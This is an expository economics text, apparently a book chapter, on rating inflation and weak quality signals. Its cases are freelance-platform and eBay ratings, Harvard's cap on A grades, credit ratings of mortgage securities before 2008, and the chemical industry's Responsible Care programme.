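They trained a statistical model on 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter in their data to predict the number of stars from the words. The model learned how many stars employers at that time gave when they wrote "good job" or "unresponsive". They then applied it to later comments. If employers had become more satisfied, their comments should have become more positive, and the predicted ratings should have risen as much as the actual ones. If employers were giving more stars for the same satisfaction, the actual ratings should have risen more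 than the predicted ones.

The actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, while the predicted average reached only 4.25. The share of the increase due to lower standards is therefore

(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) = 0.61 / 0.90 = 68%

Filippas and colleagues repeated the exercise with a model trained on 10,555 comments from a later period. They also used a simpler method, comparing the stars that came with 7,300 pairs of identical sentences from 2008 and 2015. The last column in the table shows how much of the rise in ratings is left to be explained by greater satisfaction.

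| Method | Rise in average rating | Due to lower standards | Due to greater satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the first quarter | 0.90 stars | 68% | 32% |
| Model trained on a later period | 0.90 stars | 57% | 43% |
| Identical sentences, 2008 and 2015 | 0.21 stars | 52% | 48% |

The average star rating that went with some words changed a lot. In the 2020 version of the paper, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

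Filippas and colleagues treat their estimates of inflation as lower bounds because written praise can inflate too. One employer in their data praised "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". But the method could also overestimate inflation. Suppose employers write "thank you" for work that deserves either four or five stars. If workers improve and more of this work deserves five, the average rating that goes with "thank you" will rise even though no employer has become more lenient, and the method will count the rise as inflation. Filippas and colleagues looked for selection effects that would bias their results and found no evidence of them, but a short comment is still a coarse measure of how satisfied someone is.

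The estimate has also changed between versions. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) attributed at least 35–45% of the increase to lower standards. The 2019 and 2020 versions put the share at more than 50%, and the abstract of the published article attributes "much of the observed increase" to inflation without giving a percentage. It seems safest to say that lower standards account for about half. In *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Filippas says the increase is "not because people are more satisfied", a stronger claim than his estimates support.

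### What employers said in private

An experiment run by the site provides better evidence of lower standards. From April 2013, when a contract ended, the site also asked employers whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project. It promised not to show the answers to the worker or to other employers.

About 15% of employers said in private that they would "probably not" or "definitely not" hire the worker again. In the same period, fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Among those who would definitely not hire the worker again, 29% gave one star in public, but 28% gave four or more. Hardly any employers publicly criticised a worker they had praised in private. Filippas and colleagues reported in 2017 that unhappy employers were also much more likely to leave no public rating. The public average therefore leaves out many bad experiences.

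In June 2014 the site replaced the question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over the following months the average private score fell while the average public rating rose slightly, even though the same employers were rating the same contracts. Better work probably doesn't explain both trends. But these data cover less than a year, and most of the increase in public ratings had happened long before.

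### Why the acceptable mark keeps rising

Employers may avoid giving a bad rating because the worker could complain, speak badly of them or refuse to help later. Many also don't want to damage someone's chances of finding work. In a survey by the site, 20% said they had felt pressure to leave a more positive public rating.

This explains why ratings are too high, but not why they keep rising. They keep rising only if a given rating does more harm over time. Suppose most workers on a site have about four stars, so an employer can give mediocre work four stars without hurting the worker. Then some employers, out of kindness, start giving mediocre work four and a half. As the average rises, people looking for a worker begin to treat four stars as a warning. The next employer, though no kinder than the last, has to give four and a half to avoid doing harm, which pushes the average up again. In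 one sample of Uber trips from Chicago, nearly 90% had five stars, and passengers widely understand anything less as a complaint. Since nobody can give six stars, workers of different quality end up crowded at the top of the scale, as in Kartik's model of exaggerated claims.

Filippas and colleagues also built a formal model, in which there are only two marks, good and bad. An employer who has received bad work reports it honestly if

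b > c × Δw

Here b is the value she places on telling the truth, Δw is the pay a worker loses by getting a bad mark instead of a good one, and c is the fraction of this loss that she feels herself.

For example, suppose half of all workers are strong and do a good job 90% of the time, the rest do a good job 50% of the time, and a good job is worth $1,000. If all employers are honest, a worker with a good mark will earn $190 more on the next job than one with a bad mark. As more employers lie, good marks mean less and the difference shrinks towards $133. An employer who feels a tenth of the worker's loss and values honesty at $16 would lie if all the others were honest, because telling the truth about a bad job would cost her $19. She would tell the truth again once the difference fell below $160. The market can therefore settle with some employers still honest, but Filippas and colleagues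 think it more likely that everyone ends up lying, because the benefit of honesty is probably small.

The model fits the steep rise and later leveling off in the data, but it doesn't quite capture the story about kindness. In that story, a middling rating becomes more harmful as other ratings rise, whereas in the model the penalty for a bad mark shrinks as lying spreads. The model has only two marks, so it has no middling one that could turn from acceptable to bad.

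### When private ratings became public

In March 2015, after ten months of collecting private scores, the site announced that it would use them to calculate a new public score for each worker. It would update a worker's score only after five new ratings came in, so the worker couldn't tell which employer had given which rating.

This can distinguish two motives for generous ratings. Employers who had rated generously in public only because they feared angry workers should have stayed candid in the new system, which hid their names. Hiding names would make no difference to employers who were reluctant to harm workers, because a low score could now lose a worker a job.

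The private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. At the rate Filippas and colleagues observed, the average would reach the maximum about seven years after the switch. They conclude that employers were trying to spare workers, and that anonymity isn't enough to stop inflation when ratings have consequences. Their explanation is plausible, but workers also had a reason to ask for good scores once the scores counted, and some employers may have doubted that the site would keep their ratings anonymous.

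### What eBay ratings can still reveal

The 2017 paper reports that ratings on the site became less informative about workers' quality over time, though they may still have been useful. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) estimated how quickly eBay buyers can tell good sellers from bad ones, and found that a seller's record becomes very informative after only 25 transactions.

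In Hui and colleagues' model, a seller's quality is either high or low, and high-quality sellers are more likely to give the buyer a good experience. After each purchase, the buyer revises her opinion of the seller and decides whether to leave a rating. She is more likely to leave one if she learned a lot from the purchase, and less likely if the experience was bad. The model thus allows for the same reluctance to criticise that Filippas and colleagues observed.

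They tested the model on sellers who first listed something on eBay in March 2011, and followed them for a year. As the model predicts, buyers rated a seller's early transactions more often than later ones, from which they had less to learn. Hui and colleagues also looked at negative ratings that buyers had left by mistake and that eBay later removed. While such a rating was visible, other buyers were more likely to leave a rating and more likely to make it negative.

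Hui and colleagues couldn't observe some of the model's inputs, so they asked online shoppers about them in a 2022 survey. The shoppers put the chance that a new eBay seller is high quality at 70%, for example. The researchers used these answers and the eBay data to simulate how fast buyers would learn a seller's type. After 25 transactions, which produce about 17 ratings, buyers had a more than 95% chance of identifying it correctly. They would learn faster if eBay could make everyone leave a rating, and almost as fast if it could just persuade buyers to report bad experiences as readily as good ones.

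The result is compatible with nearly all ratings being positive, because small differences add up over many ratings. Suppose that 70% of sellers are good, and that 98% of good sellers' ratings are positive, compared with 80% of bad sellers' ratings. Then about 93% of all ratings are positive, and a single positive rating raises the chance that a seller is good only from 70% to 74%. Seventeen positive ratings in a row raise it to 99%, because a bad seller would get 17 in a row only about one time in 44.

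Both findings can therefore be true. Inflation makes each rating less informative to buyers, and a long record makes up for part of the loss. The two papers also make different comparisons. Hui and colleagues compare sellers who started in the same month, so a slow change in standards would affect them all in much the same way, while Filippas and colleagues compare ratings from different years. Telling good sellers from bad ones is also easier than telling excellent sellers from good ones, which becomes difficult when most sellers have five stars. Finally, Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation in impersonal markets, and buying goods on eBay is less personal than working with someone on a project.

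The 95% figure in the eBay result comes from a simulation with only two kinds of seller, and depends partly on what shoppers in 2022 believed about them. It also assumes that a seller's quality stays the same, but a seller who becomes careless after 200 good transactions will keep an excellent record for some time. Collecting enough ratings can also be slow. A worker who takes on two large projects a year would need more than eight years to collect 17, even if every employer left one.

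### Rationing the top grade

Universities have had a similar problem with grades. An instructor who marks strictly puts her own students at a disadvantage and can't change what an A means in other courses. She may also lose students. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, told the Associated Press that professors who kept high standards saw their enrolments plummet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At Harvard University, earning straight A’s is about to get harder* (2026).

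At Harvard, A's rose from 40% of undergraduate grades in 2015 to 60% in 2025, according to a university document cited in CBS News' *Harvard faculty votes to limit number of A's awarded*. In philosophy courses there, the share rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% last year, according to the philosopher Susanna Rinard's *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (2026). In a February 2026 proposal for changing the grading system (Harvard, 2026), a faculty subcommittee put straight A's at two-thirds of all letter grades and grades of A-minus or better at almost 85%.

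None of these figures separates the effect of easier marking from that of better work. The subcommittee based its case on the crowding itself. Employers and graduate schools had told it that Harvard transcripts no longer gave them useful information. An earlier Harvard report also found that grades had become "as much a limit on effort as a spur", since students do what they need to earn an A.

Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 in May 2026 to cap A grades, according to the Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. From autumn 2027, instructors may give A's to at most 20% of the students in a course, plus four more. Everyone in a class of five can still get an A, but a class of ten can have only six and a class of 150 only 34. The cap doesn't apply to A-minuses. The faculty rejected a proposal to let courses opt out, and will review the policy after three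 years. It also voted to award internal honours by students' average percentile rank in their courses instead of their average grade.

Harvard's *A Proposal for Updating Grading Policies* (2026) limits top grades but leaves A-minuses uncapped and applies the limit uniformly. The subcommittee said, in its answers to questions about the plan, that it made these choices after learning from the mistakes of other universities that had tried to limit top grades. Alisha Holland, who co-chaired the subcommittee, told the Los Angeles Times that the narrow cap was meant to avoid significantly affecting students' averages.

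But leaving A-minuses uncapped may also just shift the crowding from A to A-minus. A class of 150 with Harvard's recent grades would have about 100 A's, 27 A-minuses and 23 lower grades. If the instructor meets the cap by turning 66 of the A's into A-minuses and changes nothing else, there will be 34 A's and 93 A-minuses. An employer can then learn much more from an A, because it identifies the top quarter of the class. But an employer can learn less from an A-minus about where a student stands near the top, because most of the class gets one. If we treat the lower grades as one group, the most information a grade can carry rises only from 1.25 bits to 1.33.

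A cap also changes what an A means, because the grade then depends partly on the other students in the course. Equally good work may earn an A in a weak class and an A-minus in a strong one. People who read transcripts without knowing about the change could misjudge students who graduate after it. To prevent this, the plan the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences described before the vote would mark the change clearly on transcripts.

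The cap hasn't taken effect, so there is no evidence yet on whether it makes grades more informative. Amanda Claybaugh, the dean of undergraduate education, has urged instructors to follow it early. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) reports that some courses in music and other performing arts are preparing by replacing impressionistic grading with more concrete criteria, which could make their grades more informative even without a cap. Others may drop letter grades altogether, which would leave employers with no grade to interpret.

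## Credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

Credit rating agencies have a stronger reason to be lenient than online buyers do, because most of their income comes from the sellers of the debt they rate. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating to tens of thousands of securities backed by American home loans, and then had to downgrade a large share of them.

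### What a AAA rating claimed

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely investors are to get their money back on time. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Their scales run from AAA, which Moody's writes as Aaa, down through AA, A and BBB to the grades for speculative debt. A AAA rating means the agency believes investors will almost certainly receive what they are owed, even in a severe recession.

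To make a mortgage security, a bank puts several thousand home loans into a pool and sells claims on the homeowners' payments. It divides these claims into layers called tranches, and any losses fall on the lowest tranche first. Suppose a pool of 1,000 equal loans is worth $100 million, and the top tranche has a claim on $80 million of it. If one borrower in ten defaults and the lender recovers half of each bad loan by selling the house, the pool loses $5 million. Investors in the top tranche lose nothing until the pool's losses exceed $20 million, which would take more than 400 defaults.

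Suppose a pool holds 1,000 mortgages, each default loses $50,000, and the top tranche loses money only after 400 defaults. The risk to that tranche depends on whether borrowers default together. If each has a 10% chance of defaulting, independently of the others, more than 400 defaults will practically never occur. But suppose there is a 5% chance that house prices collapse, in which case 48% of borrowers default, and that otherwise only 8% do. The average default rate is still 10%, but when prices collapse the pool loses $24 million, $4 million of which falls on the top tranche. An analyst who knows only the average default rate can't tell whether the top tranche is practically certain to pay in full or has a 5% chance of taking a loss.

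The lower tranches were harder to sell, so banks combined those from many pools into a new pool and cut that into tranches too. This product was called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, it created a new source of demand for the lower tranches. A CDO's top tranche is well protected if the original pools fail independently. In the price collapse above, however, every pool loses $24 million, which wipes out all of its lower tranches, so even the top tranche of a CDO made from them is worth nothing.

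In a typical deal backed by subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit records, 80–95% of the value was rated AAA. According to Fitch, about 60% of all structured products (securities made from pools of debt) were rated AAA in 2007, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. Moody's gave the rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Only six private companies in the United States had it in early 2010, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

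Downgrades aren't the same as losses. AAA securities backed directly by home loans had lost less than 6% on average by 2013, a large loss for bonds that were supposed to be almost perfectly safe, though it would be modest for risky ones. CDOs built from such securities did much more harm, accounting for 42% of write-downs at financial institutions worldwide.

### Why the issuer paid

Until the 1970s, investors bought ratings in printed manuals. Issuers then began paying for the ratings instead, and the usual explanation is that photocopiers made the manuals easy to share without paying. A rating is useful to every investor who hears of it, so each would rather let somebody else buy it. An issuer can't avoid paying so easily, because it needs the rating to sell its debt. Griffin and Tang (2009) note in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that CDO prospectuses typically made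 a minimum rating from particular agencies a condition of the sale.

The arrangement gives an agency a reason to please issuers, but also a reason to be accurate, since nobody will pay for a rating that investors ignore. Before the crisis, the reward for pleasing issuers grew quickly. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the combined yearly revenue of the three main agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from rating complex products.

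### Shopping for the best rating

A bank that disliked one agency's opinion could try another. Tom McGuire, a former head of Moody's, said that "the banks pay only if [the ratings agency] delivers the desired rating" (quoted in Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008, *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*). Griffin and Tang describe a similar arrangement for CDOs, in which an underwriter who couldn't agree with an agency could pay a small fee to break the contract and hire another.

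In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, every agency is honest and its estimates are right on average. Published ratings are still too high because issuers collect several and disclose only the best, a case of selective showing. Issuers gain more from this when the agencies disagree more. Suppose each agency's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 notches, where a notch is one step on the rating scale. An issuer that collects three ratings and shows the best gains 0.17 notches on average, which hardly justifies the effort. If the product is so complicated that the standard deviation is two notches, the issuer gains 1.7 notches. With five agencies instead of three, it gains 2.3, so more competition makes the bias worse.

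Asset complexity could explain why the trouble with ratings took so long to appear. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that issuers had little incentive to shop for the most favorable rating until banks began to sell assets complex enough for agencies to disagree about.

Rating shopping alone doesn't explain the evidence on CDOs very well. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, even though investors paid extra for the second rating. If agencies were honest and issuers hid the bad ratings, the tranches with one rating should have been riskier, because a second agency may have turned them down. Issuers also had less opportunity to hide a rating, since more than 80% of structured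 tranches had two or three.

But issuers probably did some shopping for ratings. Among structured products in general, tranches rated by S&P alone were more likely to be downgraded later. Shopping also may not show up in the published ratings, because the agencies gave banks free access to their rating software. A bank could find out the likely rating and redesign the deal before asking any agency to rate it.

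### Adjustments beyond the model

Griffin and Tang obtained data that one of the three big agencies had used to rate 916 CDOs between 1997 and 2007. The agency's model calculated how much of each deal deserved a AAA rating. To check that the model was reasonable, Griffin and Tang ran their own simple simulation on the agency's figures for the quality, correlation and maturity of the assets. Their results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the agency's model. The AAA shares that the agency actually awarded had a correlation of only 0.49 with the shares its model calculated.

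In about 84% of the deals where the AAA share differed from what the rating model allowed, the actual share was larger. The average deal got 12.1 percentage points more AAA than the model allowed.

The agency made the largest adjustments to deals with the smallest AAA share under its model. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, the model allowed 42.6% AAA and the agency awarded 69.4%. In the fifth with the highest model results, the agency awarded 85.3%, with almost no adjustment. The adjustments reduced the gap between the two groups from more than 40 percentage points to 16, so investors could learn less about a deal from the size of its AAA tranche.

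Griffin and Tang tested several good reasons an analyst might have to overrule the model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal, and none explained the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also had more downgrades by July 2009. If the analysts had known something useful that the model left out, those deals should have done as well as the rest. The 2012 published version of the paper adds that the adjustments led to "increasingly larger AAA tranche sizes".

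The agency also departed from its own definition of AAA. It set a maximum default probability for each grade, but only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs sold before April 2007 met the AAA limit. More than nine in ten met only the AA limit. This looser standard raised the AAA share of a deal by about 2.7 percentage points, less than the adjustments did. Griffin and Tang estimate that without either practice the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, and the 916 deals together would have been worth $86 billion less.

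Competition seems to have influenced the adjustments. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that S&P and Moody's often disagreed considerably about how likely a CDO's assets were to default together, and even about the assets' quality, yet typically gave the AAA rating to tranches of exactly the same size. An agency made upward adjustments when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This is catering, in which the agency changes its opinion to suit the issuer, rather than pure shopping, in which the issuer chooses among honest opinions.

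Some staff saw the danger. An S&P employee complained in an internal email in August 2006 that colleagues had become "beholden to their top issuers for revenue". The email is among exhibits released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. According to a 2003 Moody's email, the company's derivatives teams had a 96% market share against a target of 95%. It is hard to know how much weight to give such emails, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, looked through more than two million and found only a few embarrassing ones. The adjustments are better evidence because they cover hundreds of deals.

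### A new competitor

For a long time, Moody's and S&P held almost all of the American ratings market, and legislators hoped that more competition would improve ratings. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this by studying Fitch's growth. They found that as Fitch expanded, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Those ratings also became less closely correlated with the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting default.

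The last result matters most because higher ratings alone could mean that companies had become safer. An agency that has to share future business with more rivals benefits less from a reputation for accuracy, so it has less to lose by being lenient today.

However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines the question with statistical controls for this kind of problem, and the original finding isn't settled. The effect may also depend on which agency gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

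### Rules that rewarded the label

Many investors had to take ratings into account whether or not they believed them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission notes that some had to use ratings, and that regulators tied banks' capital requirements to them. Under an American rule of 2001, a bank needed $1.60 of its own capital for every $100 of AAA mortgage securities it held, compared with $8 for every $100 rated BBB. If each dollar of capital costs a bank 10 cents a year more than a borrowed dollar, a AAA rating saves it 64 cents a year per $100 compared with a BBB rating, even if the ratings are unrelated to risk.

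Opp, Opp and Harris modelled this effect in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013). In their model, rules that favour highly rated securities always increase the number of high ratings, but can make ratings either more or less informative. If the regulatory benefit is large enough, gathering information is no longer worthwhile for the agency, so it awards high ratings without doing so. Issuers still pay for these ratings because investors want the benefit.

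This removes the usual protection against a worthless signal, which is that receivers stop responding to it. A bank that learns a AAA rating means nothing still saves capital by buying the security. The model shows how this could happen, but not how much of the rating inflation before 2008 it caused.

### Bias or honest error

The agencies said they had made an honest mistake. Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that "virtually no one" had anticipated the collapse. Moody's told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that in early 2007 it believed the mortgage securities it rated had enough protection against losses (*Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, 2010).

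This view has considerable merit. The pool of 1,000 loans shows how much ratings depend on the chance of a general fall in house prices, and the agencies had little recent experience of one. Banks also structured their CDOs similarly, so one wrong assumption could make thousands of ratings inaccurate at once.

But a mistaken model can't explain why the agency overruled its model, why it usually did so in the issuer's favour, or why it was more generous when a competitor was. This evidence compares ratings with what the agency's own methods implied at the time, so it doesn't rely on hindsight about house prices. The agency's surveillance staff, who monitored CDOs after their sale, also used different assumptions from the staff who rated new deals. If the staff rating new deals had followed the surveillance procedures, about a fifth of CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed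 the key test.

Some investors knew the ratings were inflated and corrected for it, as the informed investors do in Kartik's models, while others took the ratings literally. Financial Advisor's *Concealed Danger* reports that Scott Simon, who ran mortgage investments at the fund manager Pimco, told a conference in 2005 that the agencies' models were "all insanely screwed up". He and other investors said they were demanding more protection for AAA securities than the agencies required.

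Bias probably explains less of the losses than these findings might suggest. When house prices fell, many CDOs made from lower tranches lost so much that shrinking the AAA tranche by 12 percentage points would hardly have helped. Griffin and Tang's sample also includes CDOs backed by other kinds of debt and covers only one agency. Most likely, errors about house prices caused most of the losses, and the agency separately lowered its standards to keep customers.

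The two causes are also hard to separate, because an agency that earns a fee on every deal has little reason to look for mistakes when finding them would lose it business. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's lacked the resources to do its job despite record profits, and Insurance Journal (2011) reports that both Moody's and S&P ignored internal warnings about the mortgage market.

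### Why corporate ratings held up better

The issuer-pays model can't be the whole explanation for what went wrong with mortgage securities, because the same agencies, paid in the same way, also rated corporate bonds, which had no comparable collapse. There were some bad failures, such as Lehman Brothers, which still had an A rating when it went bankrupt in September 2008.

One difference is that a company can't easily redesign itself to get a rating. A bank could change the size of a CDO's tranches until the agency's software produced the rating it wanted, leaving them just above the threshold for that rating. Companies are also simpler to assess, and they publish accounts that investors can check. Agencies therefore disagree less about them, which in Skreta and Veldkamp's model leaves issuers little to gain from shopping for ratings. In the United States, Moody's and S&P also rated most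 large corporate bonds whether or not the issuer asked them to, so an issuer couldn't hide an unfavourable rating.

Rating agencies also had more to lose by annoying a bank that arranged mortgage deals than by annoying a company that issued bonds. Thousands of companies issued bonds, but a few large banks arranged most of the mortgage deals, so losing one bank meant losing a stream of fees. A high rating on a corporate bond was also worth less to banks, because the capital rule of 2001 gave them no relief for holding highly rated corporate bonds.

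The same error does more harm to a CDO rating than to a corporate bond rating. Corporate defaults are spread over good years and bad, and misjudging one company usually affects only that company's rating. A small change in the assumed chance that loans fail together can move a CDO tranche by several grades, and the tranches that fail tend to fail together in recessions. A AAA rating therefore meant something different on a CDO than on a corporate bond, and investors who had learned to trust it on bonds had little experience with CDOs to warn them of the difference.

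### Repairs after 2008

Governments tightened supervision of the rating agencies, abandoning a light-touch approach that had relied on the agencies to regulate themselves (Mennillo and Sinclair, *A hard nut to crack*). In Europe, the European Securities and Markets Authority took over responsibility for the agencies in July 2011 (Alsakka, ap Gwilym and colleagues, 2014, *Market Impact under a New Regulatory Regime*). In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the SEC more power over the agencies. It also required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, which addresses the problem that Opp, Opp and Harris describe.

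Dodd-Frank did little to change who pays for ratings. According to Insurance Journal, a Senate panel that had spent two years investigating Moody's and S&P proposed in 2011 that the SEC rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. This would have given agencies an incentive to be accurate. Under another proposal, an independent board would assign an agency to each deal, so issuers would still pay but could no longer choose the agency. The SEC studied this idea but did not adopt it. Researchers have tested a similar change with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Making investors pay would remove the bias caused by issuers shopping for ratings, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that it could cause the market for ratings to collapse, because investors might not buy enough of them.

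The evidence on whether the reforms worked is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* finds that stronger regulatory pressure weakened rating agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win market share. That result concerns government debt, which has no tranches to redesign. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argues that the American reforms failed because regulators thwarted Congress's intent.

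Issuers still pay for most ratings. Smaller agencies such as DBRS Morningstar and Kroll have taken a sizable share of the market for rating mortgage securities from the big three. Investors therefore depend less on three companies' opinions, but issuers have more agencies to shop among for a favorable rating.

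## Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety pledge

The American chemical industry created a safety programme called Responsible Care after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Companies designed the programme for themselves, whereas rating agencies were at least separate from the banks whose securities they rated. Every member of the industry's trade association could claim to follow Responsible Care.

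Bhopal also hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little by itself to win back trust. Nash, who compared the environmental codes of several trade associations, observes that such codes have appeared in industries that the public and the government consider unsafe or untrustworthy. Companies also hoped to prevent new laws.

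### What members promised

Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified Responsible Care in October 1989, and the association made it a condition of membership. The association had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output. The program has ten guiding principles and originally had six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution, running processes safely and preparing for emergencies.

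The codes specified practices for companies to follow but not the results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. The association's policy was to expel any member that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for this reason. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

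The programme has since spread to about 60 countries, and its name can stand for different promises in different countries. According to *Voluntary Codes*, a book on self-regulation, many countries' chemical associations don't require their members to take part.

### Why a shared badge tempts poor performers

An industry's reputation is a common resource, and each company has an incentive to let others look after it. Suppose an industry has 150 companies of equal size, and one of them spends $10 million on safer plants. This improves the industry's reputation, which earns the companies an extra $30 million in total. The industry as a whole gains, but the company that paid gets back only $200,000. If it had 40% of the industry's business, it would get back $12 million, more than it spent. King and Lenox suggest that large companies such as Du Pont may have been in this position.

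The other companies can free-ride by staying out of the programme and benefiting from the industry's better reputation, or by joining and doing very little. Only the second makes the badge less informative, because companies that stay out don't display it.

Companies with the worst plants may also gain most by joining. They are the most likely targets of lawsuits, protests and inspections, and after an accident they can cite their membership as evidence that they followed accepted practice. In Spence's model, a signal separates careful senders from careless ones if the careless ones find it too costly. Responsible Care came close to the opposite, since a careless company had more to gain from joining and could keep its costs low by changing little. This made the programme vulnerable to adverse selection, in which an arrangement attracts the worst candidates, and to moral hazard, in which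 people take less care because they are protected.

A credible threat of expulsion could have helped. Suppose membership is worth $5 million a year to a company, and ignoring the codes saves it $1 million. If the association catches and expels one offender in ten each year, the company's expected loss in the first year is only $500,000, which is less than it saves. If expulsion is permanent, the company also loses the value of membership in later years, so the threat may be enough to deter it. But if the association never expels anyone, the value of membership gives companies no reason to follow the codes.

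Trade associations have good reasons not to expel members. They depend on their members' support, and competition law limits how far companies can punish one another. An expelled company also remains in the industry, so its next accident will still damage everyone's reputation. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, draws on his studies with King and with Jennifer Nash to argue that programmes without explicit penalties are likely to suffer from adverse selection and moral hazard. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective-action problems in Responsible Care.

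The American nuclear industry had a stronger threat to use against its members. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A nuclear operator can't escape the regulator by leaving the institute. The industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of government action may not be the only reason its programme worked better.

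### Who joined

King and Lenox tested these ideas with data on 3,606 chemical plants run by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. Since 1987, American plants above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members on a measure that didn't come from the programme.

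King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by how dangerous each one is, because a simple total in pounds would have been misleading. They based the weights on the smallest accidental spill that companies must report. That threshold is one pound for highly toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones, so a pound of a highly toxic chemical counts as much as 5,000 pounds of a relatively harmless one.

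They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate, and a company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size. A company could therefore make a very dirty product and still score well if its plants emitted less than similar plants.

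Members tended to be larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals than non-members. They also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry and to emit more than comparable companies in the same branch. This fits the adverse selection theory, but the pattern in 1990 could have another explanation. The association required all existing members to take part, so the first participants were largely companies that had joined earlier for other reasons, such as lobbying.

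The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test, because they knew that Responsible Care came with membership. They too were dirtier than the companies that stayed out, although the difference was smaller. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing in or that clean ones were leaving. So the badge seems never to have identified the cleaner companies, whereas the signal in the ferry harbour started out informative and lost its meaning as imitators arrived.

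An outsider could learn something from membership, but mostly about what a company produced. Membership had a correlation of 0.27 with working in a more polluting branch of the industry, but only 0.08 with emitting more than similar companies. It therefore accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how cleanly companies ran their plants. A well-informed neighbour would have ignored membership or treated it as a very slight warning.

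Outsiders seem to have given the programme more credit than this. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied how much an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. This harm increased after Bhopal and decreased after Responsible Care began. Fading memories of Bhopal might explain some of the decrease, but Barnett and King also found signs that the programme reduced the harm members' accidents did to the rest of the industry. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme answered Lenox's criticism by saying that a world summit in Johannesburg had formally recognised the programme as a leading initiative. Such recognition could impress people who could not check emissions themselves.

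### Whether members cut pollution faster

A programme can improve its members even if it attracts the worst companies. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the ten years King and Lenox studied, but from 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to what was normal for their size and branch of the industry. The average non-member's yearly improvement in total emissions was about 11 percentage points higher than in 1987–89, and the average member's was about two points higher.

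King and Lenox also compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left, which controls for lasting differences between companies. The effect was no longer statistically significant, but few companies changed their status, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme didn't speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down. They also warn that members may have reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

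In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for companies choosing whether to join. They looked for circumstances that would affect this choice without directly affecting pollution at a particular plant. An earlier version of the paper uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure doesn't directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used information on which companies had belonged to the association before the programme existed.

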